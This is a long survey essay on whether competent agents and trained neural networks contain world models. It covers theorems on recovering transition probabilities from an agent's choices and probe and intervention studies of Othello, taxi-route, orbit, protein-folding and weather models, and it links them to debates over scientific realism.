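If an agent has a failure rate of 0 at all goals up to depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, a transition probability of 0.5 can be estimated from its choices to within 0.071. For a probability of 0.01 the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. The chance that such a transition never happens in 50 attempts is 0.61, so an optimal agent chooses "at most k" even when k is 0, just as it would if the transition were impossible. The agent may therefore have missed the transition altogether, which could matter a great deal if the transition is a collision. It would have to take account of the transition only when goals allow at least 69 attempts, which requires a depth of 139.

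Greater depth can make up for poor performance. Suppose an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on every goal up to depth 1,001. Its choices still reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.071.

The result should appeal to realists because it requires no base rate. The no-miracles argument depends on how often inaccurate theories succeed by luck, but every agent that meets the theorem's condition on failure rates makes choices that fix the probabilities this closely. The premise that the agent is that competent remains uncertain, because no finite number of trials can prove it. Measuring a failure rate also requires knowing the best possible chance of success, which depends on the same probabilities we are trying to recover.

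The method recovers the probabilities the agent acts on, and we can infer that these are close to the true ones only if the agent is competent in the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent plans well from a false table of probabilities, asking it the same questions recovers the false table.

The goals in the proof are also close to being questions about probabilities. The robot uses its knowledge only to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" with its first move, and then carries out a routine. It is not very surprising that an agent that always makes this choice well has information about the probability. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably lead to similar results, but they do not prove this for everyday tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

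### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative when n is 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better in this case, because an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

A robot whose goal is to be at position 5 at the next step needs to know only which command is most likely to take it there. If that command is "forward", the robot will choose it whether it works nine times in ten or six. Its choice doesn't show that "forward" is better than "back", because if every command had the same effect, any choice would be optimal. Longer series of sub-goals require the robot to compare one chance with another, so its choices depend on how large the chances are.

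### An experiment in a small artificial environment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount of training. The researchers then offered the agents pairs of goals and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices. The average errors included these:

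| Maximum goal depth in the method | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Asking about deeper goals helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of about 50. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps give about 100 trials of each. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average.

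Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average, which is encouraging for its use on imperfect agents. But the agents had built an explicit table of probabilities from their experience and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a table from choices alone. It does not test whether an agent trained without a table would acquire the same information.

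### Randomized agents and average performance

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time. Its failure rate is therefore never above one half, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The bound is also looser. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0, the error in estimating a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.11, compared with 0.071 in the original theorem.

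Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most k of 50" is a huge list of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes could occur. For deterministic agents, a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures is enough. If "forward" works with probability 0.9, an optimal robot prefers a run of 21 successes to a single failure, since 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and the chance of a failure is 0.1. It prefers the single failure to a run of 22 successes (about 0.098). These two choices alone show that the probability is between 0.897 and 0.901.

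*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits the average failure rate instead of the failure rate on every goal, and also allows random choices. The proof depends on how much a wrong choice raises the failure rate. When the two options have chances of 0.75 and 0.25, an agent that always picks the worse one has a failure rate of 0.67, so a failure rate of 0.1 means that it picks wrongly at most 15 percent of the time. When the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, even an agent that always picks wrongly has a failure rate of only 0.04. To succeed, an agent therefore has to get a comparison right only when the difference is large enough to noticeably affect its failure rate.

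In one version of Nayebi's bound, the average error over all transitions is at most about the sum of 1.73/√N, 1.5 times the average failure rate, and a term proportional to 1/N. If the average failure rate is 0.02, the bound stays above 0.03 however deep the goals are. Because the bound limits only the average error, an agent may still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

### When the agent cannot see everything

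So far the agent has known which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomized agents holds even for a robot that sees nothing. In the proof, a robot that wanders at random eventually commands "forward" at position 4 as many times as the goal requires, and without a time limit no other plan has a better chance of success. The robot may never find out whether it succeeded. Its knowledge matters only for the first move, which has to reflect the true probability. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized.

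The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the robot's true positions. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, competence does not determine the transition probabilities. For example, in a corridor where every position looks the same, all behavior achieves such goals equally well, so the robot's choices carry no information about how it moves.

Nayebi works out what competence requires when goals concern observations. The agent bets on tests, such as whether its camera will show a door if it goes forward twice. If its average failure rate is low, it usually bets correctly when the odds are clearly uneven. It also needs memory to keep that rate low, because when two histories end with the same view but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them will often lose one of the bets.

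Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. If two buildings have identical-looking junctions, but the way to the charger is left in one and right in the other, a successful agent's memory must distinguish the buildings when it reaches the junction. If the way is left in both, the theorem does not require the agent to distinguish them, even if their floors differ in other ways. To recover each building's transition probabilities from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that probe those probabilities, and assume that the memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve those goals.

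An agent can bet perfectly on observations without revealing their probabilities. Whether a hidden coin shows heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9, the agent should bet on heads. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent switches to the lottery when that chance exceeds the test's probability of success, so the switch gives an estimate of that probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no failures, the typical error is at most 0.05.

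All the probabilities recovered in this way concern future observations, and different hidden states can produce the same probabilities. Suppose pressing a button spins a hidden wheel, and a lamp lights if the wheel stops on white. One possible wheel has a white half and a black half, and another has two white quarters and two black ones. With either wheel, the lamp lights half the time, whatever happened before. An agent that knows which wheel is being used cannot do better at any goal about the lamp than an agent that is wrong about the wheel.

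This is close to van Fraassen's position. Competence at goals about observations supports something like empirical adequacy, but it doesn't determine which of the hidden arrangements that would produce the same observations is real. It supports slightly more than empirical adequacy because the recovered probabilities also cover actions the agent never takes, whereas empirical adequacy concerns only what actually happens.

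Cifuentes's theorem covers states that the agent cannot see, and a realist might cite it for that reason. But the goals in the theorem are about those states, so somebody has to be able to tell whether the agent reached them. An engineer with a map can do this for a robot. Physicists can check claims about electrons only with instruments whose readings they interpret using theories, so the theorem gives van Fraassen no reason to think that science has successes of this kind.

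### Causes and unrealized alternatives

An agent that observes its environment fully and is perfectly competent still need not know every fact about it. Suppose that a lamp and a fan in the robot's room usually come on at the same moment. To plan perfectly, the robot needs to know how likely each combination is after each action, but not whether the lamp switches on the fan or the reverse. Almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with both. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts. If someone disconnects the lamp, it matters which device controls the other, so coping with changed environments requires more knowledge than reaching many goals in one environment.

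Nayebi shows that competence also doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a box might have two buttons, a light, and a fair coin inside that is tossed before each press. In one version of the box, the light comes on if the coin lands heads, whichever button we press. In another version, the left button works the same way, but the right button turns on the light if the coin lands tails. Each button turns on the light half the time in both versions, so an agent can be equally successful with either version. But if we pressed the left button and the light came on, pressing the right button instead would also have turned it on in the first version, but not in the second.

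The difficulty disappears if every action has only one possible outcome, because the transition probabilities then determine what each action would have led to. Otherwise, we need to know the mechanism. Scientific theories often describe mechanisms, and realists want to believe those descriptions too.

### From the theorems to real systems

Real systems do not meet the assumptions of these theorems. The main theorem requires a finite list of states, all visible to the agent, and probabilities that never change. It also requires that the agent can always return to an earlier state, which excludes breaking a vase or running out of fuel for good. Outside the experiments, nobody has a complete list of the goals at which a real agent is competent, or knows the best possible chance of reaching each one. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables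 to be equally flexible when part of its environment is hidden. The later theorems relax some of these conditions, but each relaxation weakens the result, for example by loosening the bound or limiting the conclusion to observations.

The theorems also don't show that an agent uses the information we can recover from it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that results of this kind describe only how an agent's outputs depend on its inputs, so they are compatible with any internal structure that produces this behavior. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with one. In a neural network, the internal activity determines the choices, so it must contain the information, but the information could be scattered in a form that no other part of the network uses.

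The proof applies even to an agent that relies on a lookup table. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, and 50 attempts give 51 values of k for each. A designer could store the correct first move for each of the 102,000 pairs of goals and add a fixed routine for making the attempts. We could recover accurate transition probabilities from this agent's choices, but the agent could not use them to reach any other goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table that covered every goal up to a substantial depth would be impossibly large. An agent of modest size that handles new goals of many kinds must therefore work out at least some of its answers from information that the goals share. Success on such goals is better evidence that an agent uses a world model than the recovery of the probabilities alone.

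## Experiments that compare learned models with known laws

A theorem can establish what an idealized agent must have learned, but not what a particular trained network has learned. Researchers can check what a network has learned directly when they built the domain themselves. They choose the rules of a game or the law of motion for a simulated planet, train a network only on data those rules generate, and compare what it learned with the true rules, which nobody can do for a theory of electrons.

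### The board inside an Othello player

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change color. The legal moves therefore depend on discs all over the board.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, that was trained to continue lists of Othello moves without any information about the board or the rules. After 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether the network had memorized games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was still only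 0.02 percent.

They then looked for the board in the network's internal activity using a probe, a small model trained to read some fact off that activity. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, was wrong about more than 20 percent of squares, not much better than the same kind of probe did on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong about as few as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes work too, if they are trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

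A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information the probe finds. For example, if a network only stored the list of moves so far, a powerful enough probe could work out the board by replaying the game. To test whether their network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different color for one disc, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Interventions like this identify a network's working posits and rule out the arbitrary matches behind Newman's objection.

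Later studies support this result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work shows that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves.

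### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a similar experiment with taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Their transformers received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and one from random wandering. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal. The first model found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places.

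Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has learned an accurate map. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it contains no information about the board.

They therefore added two tests. In the compression test, two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. In the distinction test, routes that end at different places should allow different continuations. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal turns to simulate detours.

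| Training rides | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A network with the true map would score 1 on both tests. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that even this network was far from recovering the street map.

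Drawing a map from a network's routes assumes that the network's mistakes come from a bad map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the wandering network and found a very accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current location with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They could also identify the next intersection for 89 percent of the legal turns they tested.

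They confirmed by intervention that the network uses this map. In 200 test scenes, they replaced the network's code for the current intersection with the code for another one near the destination. In 93 percent of scenes, the network then chose the turn that would lead from the substituted intersection to the destination. It never chose that turn without the change, and it did so in 8 percent of scenes when they substituted the code for a random intersection.

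Most of the mistakes came from errors in the network's internal record of the taxi's location. The network stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. Late in a ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The code for another intersection may then become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. The training data contained almost no rides like this. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

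*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test for a similar reason. It used destinations no farther away than those in training, so that errors in long-range planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map.

A wrong prediction therefore doesn't show that a network's map is wrong, just as Newton's laws give wrong predictions when an astronomer starts from the wrong position. But the original verdict seems right for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably locate the taxi at only 13 percent of intersections for the network trained on shortest routes and 17 percent for the one trained with altered distances. The network that was best at finding routes had one of the worst maps. Shortest routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network can predict them well without learning much about the rest of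 the city.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks had learned the true state of their domain, such as the board in Othello, by having them learn new tasks from a few examples. A network that has learned the state should rely on it when learning the new task. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines a network's predictions rather than its internal activity.

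In the Othello version, the researchers randomly label each board 0 or 1, so that all sequences of moves leading to the same board have the same label. They train the network further on 100 labeled examples, a step known as fine-tuning, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and calculate two measures:

- **Respecting state:** how often the network makes the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board.
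- **Distinguishing state:** how often it makes different predictions for two sequences that lead to different boards.

Both measures are scaled so that 1 is the best score and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that always gave the same answer would be perfectly consistent across inputs that share a state, but would fail to distinguish inputs with different states.

Vafa and colleagues also used a simpler domain, which they call a lattice. A marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays where it is, and cannot move past either end. Their transformer's top prediction was always legal on the line and 99.9 percent of the time in Othello, yet its scores were poor:

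| Transformer | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|
| Line, without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, without earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

An older type of network, an LSTM, did better on the line, with 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter lines.

The Othello networks seemed to group boards partly by which moves were legal. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

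Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to judge which color had more discs. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without that training. Predicting moves had taught it something useful about the whole board without improving either of its inductive bias scores, so the earlier results do not show that the networks had failed to learn the board.

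The researchers combine the two measures into a ratio and conclude that networks with better ratios adapt better to new questions about the board. They report the correlations without their signs. The figures they print give a negative correlation between ratio and accuracy for this question, and one of about −0.96 for a question about discs on the edge of the board. Networks with better ratios therefore tended to do worse, although this pattern is mainly due to one untrained network with an extreme ratio. The measures may still show how a network generalizes from random labels, but these data don't show that they predict how well it will learn realistic tasks.

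### Forces from orbits

In the best-known experiment in the same study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of each star and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the previous position.

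In Newtonian mechanics, the relevant state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of this state and compared its predictions with those of an oracle model given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, using 1 percent of the true forces as examples. The predictions were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe how the predicted size of the force depended on the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. Newton's law is

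F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For one sample, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. It returned a different incorrect formula for each of the five samples. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned transformer made all the predictions. The formulas probably differ from sample to sample only because no short formula described its predictions well.

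Another possible explanation for the transformer's poor performance is that a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so positions alone do not determine the force on it. The researchers addressed this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training examples. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do determine the masses, and it did no better.

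### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed its result to the fine-tuning. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces in unfamiliar conditions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance from the star. The fine-tuning examples all had stars of the same mass, which may have led the network to rely on shortcuts.

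Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovas, but the networks predicted them badly. A linear probe's estimates of energy were off by 140 percent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent because it trained the network itself to estimate energy.

Internò and colleagues are right that failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the information was missing beforehand. But Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network would use Newtonian quantities when it learned a new task, and a probe on the unchanged network can't show that. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe also differs from Newton's law, because it adds an inverse-square term to a leftover expression, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply the inverse square.

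A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), two of whom also worked on the orbit study, built random, untrained networks. Once a network had about 100 units, a linear probe could read two hidden quantities from it almost perfectly. A random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some weighted sum of its units' outputs is likely to come close to any smooth quantity.

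They therefore recommend reversing the question and asking how much of a network's activity the quantities explain. In their simulation, the quantities explained about 20 percent of the activity in a large random network and 99 percent in a network trained under conditions that favor a simple encoding. Even a high score doesn't show that the network uses the quantities. Showing that requires an intervention like the one on the Othello network.

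### Newton's forces and Kepler's ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit transformer's failure to learn Newton's law on the way Vafa and colleagues coded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with a random code, so the codes for neighboring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the best linear reading of position from these codes had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map of space, a network can't compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity. They grant that the map might exist in a nonlinear form, which seems likely given how well the network predicted positions.

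They gave their own networks the coordinates directly. When a network fed its predictions back to itself, small errors accumulated, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the networks to recover from such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks made better forecasts than networks that used bins.

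The networks still didn't encode forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened the window of earlier positions they could use. Two positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only the current and previous positions still needs the acceleration, which depends on the planet's position relative to the star. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity:

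| Positions in the window | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The Keplerian network made the better forecasts. Liu and colleagues say this is because it uses many positions, so noise in any one of them affects it less.

A window of two positions was enough partly because every star in their simulations had the same gravitational pull. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Two positions determine a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so a network would need at least three to predict the next one.

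The probes also don't show that the short-window network calculates a force and then uses it. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a network accurately predicts the third position from the first two, a linear probe may recover the force even if the network never computes it as a separate step. Researchers could test this by changing the encoded force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly. They could run the same test on the long-window network by changing the encoded ellipse.

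If the probes correctly identify how the two networks work, both predict well using different accounts of the motion. The simulated planets move in exact ellipses, so the Keplerian network's account of the orbits is correct if it represents those ellipses accurately. Kepler's account is also approximately true of real planets, because they pull on one another only slightly. Liu and colleagues therefore understate what the network gets right when they describe it as a curve-fitter that has in effect memorized its data.

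The orbits in the study by Vafa and colleagues were also exact ellipses, because the simulations left out the pull of one planet on another. Ellipses and forces therefore fit the training data equally well, and a network has to learn only the distinctions it needs for its tasks. The two accounts give different predictions when a second planet disturbs the first, and Le Verrier used such a disturbance to find Neptune. Success at predicting undisturbed orbits is good evidence that a network is accurate about their shape and timing, but little evidence about whether it contains information about forces.

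Researchers can also change a network's training to make its account more physical. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit transformers to output each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's law that the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Across five training runs, this change reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units, although results varied widely between runs.

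More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. Christou and colleagues gave another transformer a component that calculates the relative positions and motions of bodies. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of its predicted planets, which should stay constant, drifted about a third more than before.

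## What protein and weather predictors have learned

In a simulated solar system, researchers can compare a network with the law that produced its data. Nobody has a complete law for how a protein folds or how the atmosphere changes, but scientists know what effect some changes to a protein or the atmosphere should have. For example, if bulky chemical groups fill the pocket where a drug binds, the drug can't stay there. Researchers have used this knowledge to test AI systems that predict protein structures and weather very well. They change the input so that the usual answer should be wrong, then check whether the system still gives it.

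### Whether AlphaFold 2 learned an energy function

A protein folds into a shape with low energy, so anyone who could calculate the energy of every possible shape could predict the fold from the amino acids alone. AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a related protein with a mutation at one position often has a mutation at the other too. Comparing the sequences therefore shows which parts of the chain are probably close together.

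Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins only to find roughly the right shape, which it then refines with an energy function learned in training. They use "energy" for a score that is best near the real structure and tends to match how likely the protein is to take a given shape, though it need not equal the physical energy.

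To test this, they withheld the sequences of related proteins from AlphaFold 2 and supplied candidate structures through an input meant for the known structures of similar proteins. They scored each candidate by how confident AlphaFold 2 was in its output and how closely that output matched the candidate. For 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the average rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Rosetta's energy function, which scientists designed by hand, reached 0.760.

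When AlphaFold 2 had neither related sequences nor candidate structures to work from, its predictions were poor. They averaged 0.41 on the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is usually above 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold. AlphaFold 2 could therefore identify good structures that it could not find on its own.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that AlphaFold 2's score ranks candidates well only because it favors realistic shapes, whatever the sequence. Roney and Ovchinnikov fixed the shape and searched for a sequence that AlphaFold 2 would match to it. On average, 29 percent of the amino acids in these sequences matched the real protein, about as many as Rosetta gets right. Random choices among the twenty amino acids would match 5 percent.

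The learned confidence score can separate good structures from bad ones, but it ranks nearly equal candidates much less reliably. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) had AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 each generate five structures for 100 new proteins. AlphaFold 2's confidence picked out the best of the five at most 35 percent of the time, and AlphaFold 3's did so about 25 percent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. A wrong pick usually lowered the TM-score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

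In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. The probes estimated the distance between two amino acids from the Evoformer's table of pairs after each of its 48 layers. A linear probe's R² for the distances in the final prediction rose from 0.50 to 0.93 across the layers. By the ninth layer, shapes rebuilt from the probed distances had, on average, the same overall fold as the final prediction.

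So the table contains accurate distances, as we would expect from the no-miracles argument for AlphaFold 2. But a network could arrive at them by calculating something like an energy or by recognizing a familiar fold.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a molecule that binds to it. In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38 percent for the previous best method. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether this success depends on the forces that hold a ligand in place.

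They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP. The researchers replaced all eleven in three ways: with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water; and with amino acids whose size and polarity differ greatly from the originals. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

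| Amino acids around the ATP | Chance that ATP is bound in the simulation | Where four co-folding models put it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | All four in the pocket |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All four in the pocket |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two fully in the pocket, two shifted but still drawn to it |
| All dissimilar | 0.00 | All four in the pocket |

Masters and colleagues treat the results of all three changes as evidence against the models, but the glycine result is weak evidence because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. The other two results are convincing. Several of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms.

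Memorization of the CDK2-ATP complex can't be the whole explanation. The models had trained on that complex, but not on MEK1 with its inhibitor. Three of the four models still put the inhibitor in almost the same place after every change to MEK1's pocket. The fourth had failed on the unaltered protein.

Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among its more confident predictions, it placed 78 percent of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put 42 to 52 percent in the original position. The changes had some effect, but far less than they should have. Co-folding models have to put the ligand somewhere, so their output can't show that it doesn't bind. Low confidence could signal doubt, but the share of ligands that stayed in place was about the same whether confidence was high or low.

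Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in an enzyme. In their simulation, the probability that glucose was bound fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group and to 0.06 after two. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually, while Chai-1, another model, moved it out completely after the first methyl group. The researchers treat Chai-1's result as the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar usually stayed bound until the second methyl group was added.

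### Mutations throughout a protein

Feldman and colleagues made more drastic changes to the proteins themselves, replacing up to 70 percent of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins. They chose substitutions that should do the most damage, such as large polar amino acids for small water-repelling ones. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold as before for single-chain proteins with 40 percent of their amino acids replaced. Whether a protein resembled any in the training data made no clear difference.

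AlphaFold 3 always outputs some structure, even for a protein so damaged that it probably would not fold at all, which makes its confidence a fairer test than the structure. With 20 percent of the amino acids replaced, average confidence was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a trustworthy prediction. It fell below the threshold when 40 percent were replaced. Nobody made these mutant proteins in a laboratory, so we don't know exactly when each would have stopped folding, but it is hard to believe that most would have folded with so many amino acids replaced.

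The related proteins probably explain much of this. AlphaFold 3 searches a database for relatives of the input sequence, and a protein with a ruined pocket or core still has the same relatives. When Feldman and colleagues repeated the search for each mutated sequence, the predictions changed slightly less than before. ESMFold uses a protein language model instead of looking up relatives, and its predictions changed much sooner, mostly between 20 and 40 percent, though the new structures are not necessarily correct.

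A mutation that destroys an essential pocket in a protein usually harms the organism, so the surviving relatives of a protein that binds ATP tend to bind it in the same place. For natural proteins, a model that has learned this pattern can do as well as one that calculates forces. AlphaFold's record is strong evidence that it predicts the shapes of natural proteins accurately, often including their pockets. For example, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites studies in which chemists found new ligands about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones.

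The same record is weak evidence of what happens when someone breaks a protein on purpose. Roney and Ovchinnikov's result is compatible with this, because they mostly varied the shape, kept a natural sequence, and withheld the sequences of related proteins. The later studies damaged the sequence itself, and related sequences normally let the model ignore such damage.

### Disturbances in a learned atmosphere

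Researchers can test weather models in a similar way, because meteorologists know how the atmosphere responds to simple disturbances. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran an early test of this kind on Pangu-Weather, which was trained on ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than the atmosphere on any real day. At each step they subtracted the change that Pangu-Weather would have made to this average state, so that the state stayed constant until they disturbed it.

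One experiment began with an area of low pressure over the North Pacific and no wind around it. Air should start to flow toward the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it to the right until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather's forecast, the wind blew inward at about 5 meters per second after one hour. It had sped up and turned clockwise after three hours, and it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure after six. On the equator, where the rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.

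In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Systems weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. A storm that had grown rapidly instead died out when they removed all the water vapor. This is physically right, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapor.

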